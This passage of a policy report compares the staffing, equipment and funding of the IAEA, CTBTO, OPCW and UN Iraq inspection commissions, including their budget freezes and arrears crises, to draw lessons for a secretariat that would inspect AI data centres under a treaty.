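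Both organisations have relaxed their tenure limits when experience was hard to replace. An AI secretariat should expect the same pressure from the start. It could set a normal term of seven years and let a fixed share of specialists stay longer, under rules that member states agree before anyone asks for an extension. Otherwise, member states could end up disputing each exception because of the nationality of the person who benefits.

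The right contract length also depends on the job. Long contracts make sense for inspectors who check seals and chip inventories, because they become more useful with every visit to a site. Specialists who review training code may become less useful after several years away from model development, so shorter contracts make sense for them. However, short contracts would worsen the conflict of interest for code reviewers who might next work for a company they inspect. A ban on joining an inspected company for a year or two after leaving would reduce that conflict, but the secretariat would probably have to pay people during the wait.

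### Experts and equipment from member states

Twenty-three states and the European Commission run support programmes that supply IAEA safeguards with equipment, research, training sites and people. These programmes had 281 tasks under way in 2024–2025. Australia, for example, provided computer-vision software for a robot that checks spent fuel under water, and Finland and Sweden helped to test the robot at nuclear plants.

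The United States set up the first of these programmes in 1977. The State Department pays for it, and Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre in New York State, manages it. The programme recently gave the IAEA an unattended system that measures the uranium in cylinders at enrichment plants. It also pays for cost-free experts, who generally work on equipment, software, analysis or training rather than as inspectors. The IAEA reports support by task, not by person, so it is hard to tell how many such experts each country provides.

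These experts usually work under IAEA contracts and rules even though a government pays for them. The agency's statute forbids staff to take outside instructions or reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. In 1997 the Board of Governors approved a system for protecting confidential safeguards information. Staff may see only what they need for their work, and the department keeps its more sensitive data on computers with no connection to the internet. Restricting access is more dependable than relying on a promise of loyalty, because a manager can check who opened a file but can't check an expert's loyalties.

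Support programmes are a cheap way to obtain rare skills. The agency may need a specialist in a new sensor for only two years, and a national laboratory that already employs one can provide that person much faster than the agency could create and fund a new post. Donors also pay for experiments that may fail, which a secretariat with a tight budget might never try. Voluntary contributions were about 15% of the department's spending in 2023, and that share probably understates the value of help in kind, such as the use of a reactor for training.

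Voluntary funding also gives donors influence over what the agency does. The article on nuclear-news argues that it can give donors disproportionate influence over priorities and weaken the agency's neutral character, but gives no example of a donor distorting an inspection. Donors are more likely to affect which projects go ahead. In its programme and budget for 2026–2027, the IAEA marks activities that depend on voluntary money as "unfunded", and donors can decide which of them to support, though member states see the list first.

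Donors have also helped with the methods the IAEA uses to decide how closely to watch each country. The department estimates how long a state would need to make material for a bomb by various routes, and it inspects the shorter routes more intensively. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped to define a model secret facility, with standard processing times, for these estimates. The group included Russia, the United States, Brazil and Germany, which made it harder for any one government to tilt the results in its own favour, because a biased assumption would have had to get past experts from several rivals.

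Donated equipment can also bring later costs. A donor may get the credit for a new device and leave the regular budget to pay for its replacement ten years later. The department has about 55,600 items on its register, which cost more than €259 million. It expects replacement costs to exceed past funding levels starting in the late 2020s.

In the 1990s governments lent more than a hundred military officers to the UN's peacekeeping department at no charge. Poorer countries objected that most of the officers came from rich states, which could afford to lend people and so gained posts and influence. In 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase out such loans, except for short-term needs that required very specialised skills. An AI secretariat could adopt a similar exception from the start, limit the share of experts from any one country, and have permanent employees make the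 final judgement on whether a state has complied.

Donors to the IAEA have another reason to be generous, which may not apply to AI. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all run support programmes. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they accept inspections only at selected facilities, so their experts mostly help the agency inspect other countries. Under an AI treaty, the states best able to lend experts would also face the most inspections. An American engineer who designed a monitoring device for Chinese data centres would know its weaknesses, and so might the American government. Rival states would want to examine the design together or build separate devices and compare the results.

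### Recruiting from a faster-moving field

The physics a nuclear inspector learned at university does not go out of date, and reactors and enrichment plants often run for decades. The private market for nuclear specialists is also fairly small. A P-3 post at the IAEA in Vienna can compete with a job at a national laboratory, but not with one at a leading AI developer.

This difference matters less for posts that involve counting chips, checking seals and reading power meters. These tasks require care and some training, and the IAEA's way of recruiting mid-career scientists and engineers should work for them. But the agency's experience is a poor guide to hiring the few people who can review training code.

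Training inspectors quickly would be difficult even for the easier posts. The IAEA's introductory course alone lasts longer than the 120 days that MIRI's treaty would give states to move their chips. At eleven trainees per course, it would take 33 courses to train 360 inspectors. A treaty with such a deadline would require training inspectors before it took effect or borrowing them for the first year or two.

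Those trainees would need real data centres to practise in. The IAEA can turn to 23 states with support programmes and to facilities whose operators have known inspectors for decades. An AI secretariat would have to ask companies to open sites where they run valuable models and where computing time is in high demand. It could buy a cluster of a few hundred chips to teach inventory checks and the use of meters, but that would not prepare inspectors for a site with a hundred thousand. The treaty could instead oblige each large operator to provide a set number of training days a year, so that the secretariat did not depend on favours from the companies it would inspect.

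## What the nuclear-test monitoring network cost to build and run

While IAEA inspectors travel to the sites they check, the CTBTO relies mainly on fixed instruments that send readings to Vienna continuously. Its accounts are relevant to how much money sensors save after the expense of installing, repairing and replacing them, which the paper designs left open.

### From a sensor to a bulletin

The network, called the International Monitoring System, will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when complete. The table uses figures from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

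| Facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Waves in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | Waves in the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles in the air | 80 | 73 |
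| Radionuclide laboratories | Radioactive material in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
| Total | | 337 | 307 |

Forty of the radionuclide stations will also monitor for radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground explosion. By the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 26 of these systems.

Stations authenticate their readings and send them by satellite, mobile network, internet or land line to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which can tell if someone has altered them. Software there picks out signals, works out which ones came from the same event, and estimates where and when it happened. Analysts then correct the results and issue the Reviewed Event Bulletin. All signatories receive the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspected nuclear explosion within hours of it, according to the CTBTO (2026). Radioactive traces may later show that the explosion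 was nuclear. Each government draws its own conclusions from the shared data, and the secretariat doesn't accuse anyone of cheating.

The network was useful long before it was finished. *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System* (Pérez Campos, 2025) compares its performance in North Korea's six nuclear tests. In October 2006, with 53% of the facilities installed, 22 stations detected the first test and narrowed its location to 880 square kilometres. In September 2017, with 90% installed, 134 stations detected the sixth and narrowed its location to 109 square kilometres. Much of that improvement came from the larger explosion, which had a magnitude of 6.1 rather than 4.1. The tests of February 2013 and January 2016 are a fairer comparison because they were almost equally strong. The organisation installed 15 more facilities between them, yet the area grew slightly, from 181 to 193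 square kilometres. Those 15 facilities therefore did little to improve location at this test site, though they may matter more elsewhere.

### What it cost to build

The secretariat started work in March 1997. Installing half of the network took more than nine years, and reaching 90% took about twenty. At the end of 2025, twenty stations were still missing, and work on thirteen of those had not started. Remote sites and politics each caused some of the delay, and the organisation credits recent progress in several countries to political agreements.

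Technical experts from the signatory states drew up the first cost estimates in April 1997. Their plan is in the CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) and can be compared with the later record.

| Item | 1997 plan | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $130–140 million still to spend on the whole system | $558 million for installing and upgrading stations, 1997–2025 |
| Yearly cost | $50 million to run the system and $30–40 million for verification staff | Budget of $139 million for 2025, including administration |
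| Data centre staff | About 125 | 103 at the end of 2025 |
| Time until the data centre passes its acceptance test | 21 to 34 months, adding up the planned phases | Test plan still in draft in 2025 |

The later investment figure includes almost three decades of upgrades, and American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so it is impossible to say how far construction alone ran over its estimate. The planners expected verification to cost $160–180 million a year in today's money, which is more than the whole organisation's current budget. However, the network is still incomplete, host countries pay for part of it, and the organisation has put off replacing some old equipment.

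The planners misjudged the schedule more than anything else. They expected the data centre to be ready for full operation within three years, but the final stages depended on data from a network that took decades to build and on a treaty that has never entered into force.

The cost of a station varied widely with its location and the equipment already there. The 1997 plan set aside $1.4 million for a new seismic array (a group of linked sensors) at Luxor, Egypt, and $1.1 million for one at Makanchi, Kazakhstan. Improving an existing array at Lahti, Finland, would cost only $70,000. Surveying a site for an infrasound station cost about $30,000 on average, while a survey for a hydroacoustic station in the remote Crozet Islands was expected to cost $400,000. The $558 million works out to about $1.9 million for each of the 301 stations installed by the end of 2025, including upgrades.

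### What it costs to keep running

The CTBTO's budgets from 1997 to 2025 totalled $3.15 billion, according to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), with euros converted at the July 2025 rate and no adjustment for inflation. About 80% went to verification, including $558 million for installing and upgrading stations. The rest of the verification money, almost $2 billion, or about $3.50 for every dollar spent on installing and upgrading stations, went to other work such as operating stations, processing data and preparing for inspections.

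Spending in 2025 was $158 million, more than the year's budget because it included money from earlier years. Of this, $23.5 million came from the Capital Investment Fund, which pays for installing and upgrading stations. The organisation certified only one new station that year, so most of the fund's money probably went to replacing old equipment. It worked on 62 replacement projects and finished 13.

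Processing the data takes more people than looking after the stations. The data centre employs 103 of the 218 staff who work on verification, and the division in charge of the stations employs 78. The 1997 plan allowed $9 million to set up the data centre, then $2 million a year for new equipment and $3–4 million for operations, excluding salaries. Assuming each of the centre's 103 employees costs $175,000 a year, salaries come to about $18 million a year, twice the planned set-up cost.

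Those planners also got much of the software for free from a prototype centre in the United States. Governments had developed it during an earlier international trial. Member states still donate software. The data centre is building its new system for analysing seismic and sound signals on an American program, and Norway and France have contributed other parts. Software donated to an AI secretariat could cause the same distrust between rivals as donated devices.

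Old equipment is now the biggest financial problem. A CTBTO survey of station operators found that most station systems have been in use for more than 16 years. *The development of a long term strategy for the sustainment* (Perez Campos and Grobbelaar, 2025) warns that spare parts are running out, that suppliers may disappear and that stations of the same age could fail together. It assesses the network's needs over twenty years and finds a "critical funding gap". At the 2025 rate of 13 completed projects a year, renewing every certified station and xenon system once would take about 25 years. Some projects replace only part of a station, so a complete renewal would take longer.

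Even a network of fixed instruments needs many visits and deliveries. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, on site or remotely, and the organisation sent 350 shipments to 63 host countries. Repairing one broken undersea cable at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, required a site visit, a specially ordered length of cable and a suitable ship. The repair was scheduled for 2026.

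### Who owns and operates the stations

Under the treaty, each station belongs to the state that hosts it or takes responsibility for it. That state also operates it, usually through a national research institute or a contractor. The secretariat sets the technical standards, certifies the stations and pays the operators of most types under contract. The organisation's 325 employees are therefore only some of the people who keep the network running.

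Host countries must pay for the upkeep of auxiliary seismic stations, while the organisation pays only to authenticate and transmit the data. This saves it money on more than a third of the stations, but some developing countries can't afford the repairs. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation in 2025 under a programme that the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help to fund. In 2024 the auxiliary network delivered 84% of the data it should have, the lowest share of any station type. The primary seismic network, which the organisation pays for, delivered only 88%, so central funding doesn't guarantee reliable data.

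The organisation also needs host states to let its equipment in. Facility agreements exempt it from taxes and customs duties and speed up repairs. After almost three decades, only 50 of the 89 host states have signed such an agreement or a similar arrangement, and 42 of these are in force. An AI treaty could avoid years of separate negotiations by putting the same terms in its main text.

### Paying for a body whose treaty is not in force

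The treaty will take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and the negotiators wanted the monitoring system to be ready on that day. The signatories therefore set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, with a provisional secretariat to build the system. Nine of the 44 states have not ratified the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia, and the head of the secretariat was still urging them in August to act without delay (Floyd, 2026).

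Every signatory belongs to the Commission and owes it yearly dues, even if it has not ratified the treaty. The dues follow the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership (Mayhew and Höfter, *Navigating the CTBTO*, 2024). A state that hasn't paid in full within a year of the request loses its vote, unless the Commission accepts that the state couldn't pay. Members try to make all decisions by consensus, so a single government can delay a budget.

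The CTBTO appropriated about $27.5 million for its first year, and its regular budget had reached $117.4 million by 2012, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Member States Take Test-Ban Verification To Next Level*. The budget has grown much more slowly since then, and members froze it in nominal terms for 2026–2027. By the end of 2025, they had paid only about 84% of that year's dues.

The freeze has made one-off money more important. When the organisation had $26.1 million left over from 2022–2023, members let it keep $12.4 million that they could have claimed back, and $9.9 million of that went to maintaining stations. Voluntary contributions help less. The EU has given more than €36 million since 2006, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026). That averages about €1.8 million a year, or roughly 1% of the organisation's yearly budget.

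Members can also argue for spending less because the treaty's future is uncertain. Mayhew and Höfter report that some states consider the network provisional and don't think it should be fully maintained until the treaty takes effect. Others reply that neglect will make maintenance more expensive later and that the data are already valuable. Their case is strong, since the network has detected six nuclear tests and 22 states have signed agreements to use its data for tsunami warnings.

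A preparatory commission for an AI treaty could hire staff, agree technical standards, build a data centre and test sensors at sites whose owners volunteered, all before every required state had ratified the treaty. But it would probably lack the right to enter a site against the owner's wishes. The CTBTO has 33 people preparing for on-site inspections, but no state can request one until the test-ban treaty is in force. Its monitoring stations are already useful because they detect explosions from far away.

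### Would sensors in data centres cost less?

The biggest difference between the two kinds of monitoring is distance. North Korea has never signed the test-ban treaty, yet stations in other countries recorded all its declared tests. A power meter or network tap covers only the building where it is installed. A half-built network of data-centre sensors would therefore leave half the sites unwatched, while half the seismic stations could still cover most of the world. The cost of monitoring data centres would also rise with every new site, whereas 321 stations are enough to monitor nuclear tests however many places a state might use.

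Seismic stations' readings can also be checked against each other, so a government that tampered with its own station would have to explain why dozens of others had recorded something different. In a data centre, a few devices might be the only independent source of information, and the operator would control the power, the cooling and the doors around them. The CTBTO leaves maintenance to its hosts, but it would be much riskier to let the operator's employees maintain these devices. A secretariat would have to send its own technicians or install several devices of different designs, and either would offset part of the money saved on inspectors.

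AI equipment also changes faster. Seismometers can work for decades, but chip makers release new generations every year or two, and each could require new sensors or at least new tests. If an AI secretariat equipped 300 sites at $1.9 million each, the CTBTO's average per station, the total would be $570 million. Replacing all the equipment every 20 years would cost about $29 million a year, not far from what the CTBTO's capital fund spent in 2025. Replacing it every five years would cost $114 million a year, not counting staff. The price per site could be much lower, because factories could mass-produce power meters, or much higher if rival states insisted on building and checking every device together.

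Data volume would be another problem. The whole nuclear-test network transmits about 36 gigabytes a day, including the data centre's reports. A single 400-gigabit link, of the kind used between AI chips, can carry that much in less than a second. Network taps would therefore have to analyse or sample traffic on site, so the secretariat would need trusted computers in each data centre as well as analysts at its headquarters. Seismic data go to every member state, but the taps' results could not, because they would often contain trade secrets. Seismic data also help countries warn of tsunamis, which the taps' results would not, so an AI secretariat would have fewer ways to persuade members that the system was worth paying for in quiet years.

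Fixed instruments reduce spending on travelling inspectors, but they are expensive themselves. The CTBTO spent about $490,000 per employee in 2025, while the IAEA's safeguards department spent about €220,000 per employee in 2023. The comparison is rough because the CTBTO figure covers the whole administration and the IAEA figure covers one department. Still, a budget based on staff numbers would badly underestimate what an organisation like the CTBTO needs. An AI secretariat that relied on sensors would need a replacement fund from the first year, with contributions tied to the expected life of the equipment.

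India, Pakistan and North Korea have carried out every declared nuclear test since the treaty opened for signature, and none of them has signed it. The network has therefore never caught a state that pays for it. An AI secretariat would monitor its largest contributors every day, and the CTBTO's accounts don't show whether those states would keep paying if it caught them breaking the rules.

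## Budget freezes, late dues and withheld contributions

The United States and China are the two largest contributors to both the UN and the IAEA. In 2025 and 2026 China paid late, the United States withheld much of what it owed, and several bodies came close to running out of cash. Most American complaints were about the UN in general, but the shortage also affected organisations that inspect nuclear and chemical sites.

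### From a budget to national bills

Members of a treaty body first agree on a total budget. A scale of assessments, which gives each state a percentage share, then turns the total into bills:

bill = budget × the state's share

The UN bases each member's share of its regular budget on national income, population and debt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and members revise the shares every three years. No share may exceed 22%, the American rate. China's share is 20% and Japan's is 6.9%. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, so a 22% share is $759 million, but adjustments bring the American bill to $767 million, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

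The United States and China are together responsible for about 45% of the IAEA's regular budget, according to nuclear-news. An AI agreement led by those two states, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, would depend on them even more.

The scale also explains much of the fighting over budgets. If UN members add $1 million to the budget, the United States pays $220,000 and the states with the smallest bills pay about $10 each, but each state has one vote in the General Assembly. Schaefer (2026) testified at a congressional hearing in April that the United States owes more for the regular and peacekeeping budgets than 184 other members combined.

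### Two kinds of freeze

Large contributors have responded by insisting on limits to budget growth. Suppose a secretariat starts with an annual budget of €100 million and prices rise 3% a year. The table shows its budget under each policy, in millions of euros.

| Year | Zero real growth | Zero nominal growth | What the frozen budget buys, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
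| 5 | 115.9 | 100 | 86.3 |
| 10 | 134.4 | 100 | 74.4 |

The frozen budget loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years. Over the decade, the secretariat receives about €181 million less than it would have under zero real growth. If salaries kept pace with prices and the secretariat cut posts to stay within budget, the number of inspectors would fall from 360 to about 268.

Even zero real growth is effectively a cut if the work expands. If the number of large data centres doubled every five years, as one of Baker's sources said it recently had, it would quadruple in ten. A secretariat under zero real growth would have a quarter as much money per site, and one under zero nominal growth would have less than a fifth.

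The Geneva Group, made up of large, mostly Western contributors, has worked to restrain spending across the UN system since the 1960s, when membership was growing fast. According to nuclear-news, the group began to impose zero real growth in the 1980s and later moved to zero nominal growth. In March 1991, a UN committee noted that governments still insisted on zero real growth, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *Jointly financed activities*.

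The large contributors have a reasonable case for freezing the budget. They can't easily vote down new spending, and their governments have to justify the bill to taxpayers. Some members of Congress doubt that the UN is an efficient use of American taxpayers' money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). A fixed budget also forces members to drop old tasks before they add new ones. The UN needs some of that pressure, since its members have given it nearly 4,000 mandates.

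Critics object that a uniform freeze ignores what each body does. The article on nuclear-news calls zero growth a blunt instrument and notes that the IAEA's resources shrank while its membership grew and it took on difficult inspections in Iraq and Iran. According to *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the agency now works under zero nominal growth and has looked for savings in areas including staff benefits. An AI secretariat could hardly afford to limit its budget and benefits in this way, because engineers' pay at AI companies may rise much faster than prices.

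Under a freeze, members also compete over what remains. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that safeguards take most of the IAEA's regular budget and leave technical cooperation, which helps developing countries use nuclear technology, dependent on voluntary money. "Most" is probably an exaggeration, since the safeguards department's €162 million in 2023 was less than half of the regular budget, judging by the total the agency billed its members for 2025. Iran also has an obvious interest in a smaller safeguards department, because its nuclear programme is a major focus of inspections. But the complaint would appeal to any member that has little to inspect and joined for the technical help. If an AI treaty promised poorer states access to computing power or training, funding that help from a separate budget would be safer, because these states would then not gain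 from cuts to inspections.

### The crises of 2025 and 2026

The UN ended 2025 with record regular-budget arrears of $1.57 billion (United Nations, *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*, 2026). At the end of April 2026, the United States owed $2.04 billion and China $429 million. In May, the UN's management chief, Catherine Pollard, warned that it had enough cash to meet its legal obligations only until mid-August. On 1 July, the UN's controller said there was no cash beyond August (Louis, *UN risks going broke by August end*, 2026).

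Payments from the two largest debtors then eased the crisis. China had paid its full bill of more than $641 million by early September, according to Sputnik's *聯合國秘書長辦公室：中國已繳納聯合國常規預算會費* (2026). In August the State Department told Congress it was sending $725 million, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The money apparently arrived, because American arrears to the regular budget had fallen to $1.31 billion by 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026).

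In October, UN members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping, according to *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (Bhardwaj, 2026). The United States owes about 90% of the regular-budget debt.

The shortage particularly harmed investigations. According to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026), the UN human rights office's monitoring missions dropped from 11,000 in 2024 to 5,000 in 2025, after both its regular and voluntary income fell. Many UN teams investigating atrocities had only 40 to 60% of their budgeted staff. The inquiry into abuses in eastern Congo that the Human Rights Council set up in February 2025 didn't hire its first team members until June 2026. A new AI inspectorate could have the same problems if it had a legal mandate but no cash to hire staff.

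The IAEA's troubles became public in November 2025, when Grossi, its director-general, described a serious cash shortage caused by late dues, according to EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). In May 2026, members still owed €124.2 million, equal to nearly a third of the 2025 bill, and EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. In June, Grossi said the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid for 2026. The agency got past August, but the crisis continued when members met in Vienna in September.

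The IAEA has so far largely kept up its inspections by drawing down its cash. In 2025 it spent 99.8% of its regular budget and carried out only slightly fewer verifications than the year before. The UN, by contrast, responded to its own cash shortage by spending less. The IAEA's approach protects inspections only as long as unpaid contributions eventually arrive.

Grossi had given almost the same warning in September 2023. Members then owed more than €200 million, and 44% of them were in arrears, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Grossi said the agency might have no money for salaries or lighting in a month, and could name only one earlier crisis like it, in 1995. He also said no other international body was in the same position, but that was no longer true by 2026. The agency's next crisis came about two years after his 2023 warning.

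The OPCW's crisis is the most recent. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November 2026 that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of the United States. At a share of about 22%, the American bill would be about €18 million, close to the whole gap. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) that Dallafior had ordered every branch of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December and review its plans for 2027. The pause could interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, which became possible only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

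By 15 June, 90 states had paid their 2026 dues to the CTBTO in full, and another 29, including China and Russia, had paid in part, according to its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The United States is on neither list, so it had apparently paid nothing towards that year's dues, though it may have paid since.

### Paying late and refusing to pay

China has paid its UN dues in full every year, but well after the deadline. It finished paying on 27 December in 2024, on 29 October in 2025 and by early September in 2026. These delays leave no debt at the end of the year, but they force the UN to operate for months without much of the fifth of its income that China provides.

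In a joint statement with developing countries, China argued that UN reform "is not simply about cutting budget or downsizing staff" and should put development first. It has also used budget negotiations to attack work it dislikes. According to Human Rights Watch, China, backed by Russia, recently tried to remove the funding for many human rights posts in peacekeeping missions. A member of an AI treaty could similarly pay every bill on time and vote for the total budget, then try to remove the posts of the people who inspect its data centres.

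The United States paid nothing towards its UN regular-budget dues in 2025, according to Yeo (2026). The administration accuses the UN of inefficiency, corruption and hostility to the United States and Israel. It has made payment conditional on reforms, including cuts to senior posts, changes to the pension system and an end to Chinese payments into a discretionary fund in the Secretary-General's office. A UN spokesman replied that dues are "a treaty obligation", according to *US Won't Pay UN Dues Unless China Cuts Contributions*.

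Some American arrears have other causes. The American and UN fiscal years start at different times, which delays payments even in good years. In 1994 Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25%, but the UN's scale now sets that share at 26.15%. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.4 billion, the difference is only about $62 million a year, but the cap had produced more than $1 billion in arrears before the present dispute began. The State Department classifies only $153.4 million as "policy-based withholdings". Washington says its total debt is much lower than the UN's figure of more than $4 billion.

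Approval by a legislature doesn't guarantee payment. In February 2026 President Trump signed a law that provided $3.1 billion for dues to the UN and other international organisations, but the executive branch has wide freedom to decide which bodies receive the money and when. With Congress's consent, the administration also cancelled about $2 billion already approved for such contributions in the 2025 fiscal year. An AI secretariat would therefore need the support of both Congress and the White House every year.

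Governments that support verification in principle may still limit its funding. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes limits on American funding for two agencies that the State Department credits with advancing national security.

A state can also get results by withholding contributions. In the late 1990s the United States owed the UN large arrears and was close to losing its General Assembly vote. Congress agreed to pay in return for reforms, and the settlement, known as the Helms-Biden agreement, lowered the American share of the regular budget. Supporters of the present policy can reasonably cite it as a precedent. Opponents in Congress reply that a country that doesn't pay has less influence over reform. Neither side has good measurements. The State Department's inspector general found in January 2026 that the responsible bureau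 had struggled to track the results of its reform efforts.

Some of the conditions Congress attaches to its funding would be dangerous for an inspectorate. It now requires international recipients to sign agreements giving American auditors access to their financial data, and by June 2026 no UN entity had signed one. Auditing is a fair demand in most organisations, but an AI secretariat's travel bills and equipment orders could reveal which sites it planned to inspect. The treaty should therefore leave audits to an outside auditor whom all the members choose.

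### Loss of the vote and other penalties

Members of the UN lose their General Assembly vote when their arrears reach two years' dues. The rule has had little effect on Venezuela, which had already lost its vote and still owed $38 million in January 2026. It may have more effect on the United States. Two years of American dues come to about $4.4 billion at the 2026 rate, and by the end of September the country owed about $4.26 billion for the regular and peacekeeping budgets. Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters that the United States would probably lose its vote in January 2027 if it made no further payments after the $725 million. That deadline may help explain the August payment, but the US government gave no reason for it.

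Human Rights Watch objects that a debtor can keep its vote by making a small last-minute payment. It can, but once a state has reached the threshold, it must pay about a full year's dues every year to stay below it. The rule therefore limits how much a state can owe but doesn't make it pay on time. The threat of losing a vote is also weak against a great power such as the United States, which would keep its Security Council veto.

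The IAEA has a similar two-year rule, which nuclear-news credits with preventing long defaults, but the United States and China could together withhold almost 90% of one year's budget before either lost its vote. The CTBTO's limit is one year, but it collected only about 84% of its dues for 2025. If an AI body required the two countries to agree on every decision, suspending one country's vote would give the other sole control, and the suspended country would probably withdraw from the treaty.

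A penalty might work better if it took away something a government values more than a vote. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, cancelled the appointment of a senior American official as its deputy head because the United States was late with its payments. An AI secretariat could reserve its senior posts for nationals of states that have paid. It could also delay a debtor's access to inspection reports. That would hurt more, but a government that couldn't see what its rival was doing might stop complying.

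### Reserves, refunds and borrowing

A working capital fund helps with late payment much more than with withholding. If the IAEA spent evenly through the year and every member except the United States and China paid on 1 January, it would have 55% of its budget, enough to last until about 20 July. A reserve worth 10% of the budget would carry it to late August, and it would need a reserve of 45% to last all year. Late dues refill the fund when they arrive, but if the two states never paid, even the 45% reserve would be gone after one year.

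The EU said in November 2025 that the cash shortage showed how important the IAEA's fund was, and asked to see Grossi's proposal for it. An AI treaty could need a smaller reserve if it set a lower ceiling on each country's share of the budget. If the two largest members each owed 10% and had not paid, the other members' dues would last until mid-October. But the other members would have to pay much more under such a ceiling, and some might refuse to join.

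The UN's refund rule made its shortage worse. It required the organisation to credit any unspent budget towards members' future dues, even if that money had never been paid in. Suppose a body has a budget of $100 million and a member with a 22% share pays nothing. The others pay $78 million, and the body spends only that. It then credits the missing $22 million to all members in proportion to their shares, which takes about $17 million off the paying members' next bills. Its income falls to about $61 million in the second year and $47 million in the third.

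The credits arrive later in practice, but the sums are large. UN officials expected to credit nearly $300 million in 2026, according to Reuters' *UN aims to fix budget rule cutting cash availability amid crisis* (2025), and Pollard warned of $1.3 billion in 2027, including peacekeeping. The United States received a credit of about $65 million for 2024 even though it had not paid its share. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN refunds only money it has received. The change stops unpaid dues from reducing later bills but does not help collect them. An AI treaty should adopt the new rule from the start.

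Borrowing has the same limits as a reserve. The General Assembly lets peacekeeping missions pool their cash and draw on a common reserve fund, but Pollard said these tools were not enough. In 2023 Grossi thanked the American ambassador for letting the IAEA use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. A loan can be sensible when a state like China is late but has a record of paying by the end of the year, but it only adds to the other members' debts when a government refuses to pay.

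### Early payment and voluntary money

The UN publishes an honour roll of states that pay within 30 days of receiving their bills, and 55 qualified in 2026. By the end of April, 106 members had paid in full, up from 101 a year earlier, and the UN had collected about half of the year's dues. Public recognition may have helped a little, but it can't solve the problem, because even if every member except the United States and China paid on the first day, the UN would have only 58% of its budget.

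A discount might interest a finance ministry more than an honour roll. A 2% reduction for paying in January would have saved China about $13 million in 2026. A discount would do little, however, to persuade a government that objects to the organisation itself. Pollard suggested the cheaper option of asking members to say in advance when they would pay. The UN holds back spending when it doesn't know what payments to expect, so even a firm date in September would help it plan.

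Voluntary contributions have filled some gaps, and nearly three-quarters of all UN funding is now voluntary. Weinlich (2023), in a policy brief for the G20 group of large economies, warned that such money becomes less predictable as political divisions grow. The United States has since confirmed this by cutting most of its voluntary funding while withholding its dues. The World Food Programme, which relies on voluntary money, announced in 2025 that it would cut 30% of its staff. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Voluntary money is therefore an unreliable backup for unpaid dues when the largest donor is also the member withholding them.

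A budget freeze also increases donors' influence. According to nuclear-news, some governments held down the IAEA's regular budget as a matter of policy and paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. In the ten-year example above, a secretariat under zero nominal growth would need donors to fund about a quarter of its original work. Donors could then pay for the parts they liked and let the rest lapse without voting against an inspection. An AI secretariat could accept gifts for research and training but pay for all its inspections from assessed dues.

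Paying several years ahead would offer better protection, but the closest recent UN example is eleven members paying their 2026 dues before the UN had sent the bills. The cash would have to leave the national treasury, not just be promised, since the American government has cancelled money that Congress had already approved. An AI treaty could require each large member to deposit a year's dues before its rights take effect, and let the secretariat draw on the deposit whenever that member's payment is overdue. For the force of 800 inspectors, costed earlier at about €550 million a year, deposits from two states with a combined share of 45% would come to about €250 million. If one of them stopped paying, the secretariat could keep working for a year while the members looked for a settlement or another source of money.

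## The two United Nations inspection commissions in Iraq

The two UN commissions that searched Iraq for banned weapons had similar powers but were staffed and funded differently. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM, 1991–1999) borrowed almost all its experts from governments, and for its first five years its money came mainly from donations and frozen Iraqi assets. Its successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC, 1999–2007), hired its own staff and paid them from Iraq's oil revenue. Neither relied on assessed contributions, so both avoided the late payments that trouble the IAEA and the OPCW.

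Both commissions worked for the Security Council. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, which set the terms of the Gulf War ceasefire, the Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The commissions dealt with these weapons and the IAEA with nuclear ones. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that future inspectorates are unlikely to have such powers, which the Council imposed after a war.

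### Borrowed inspectors

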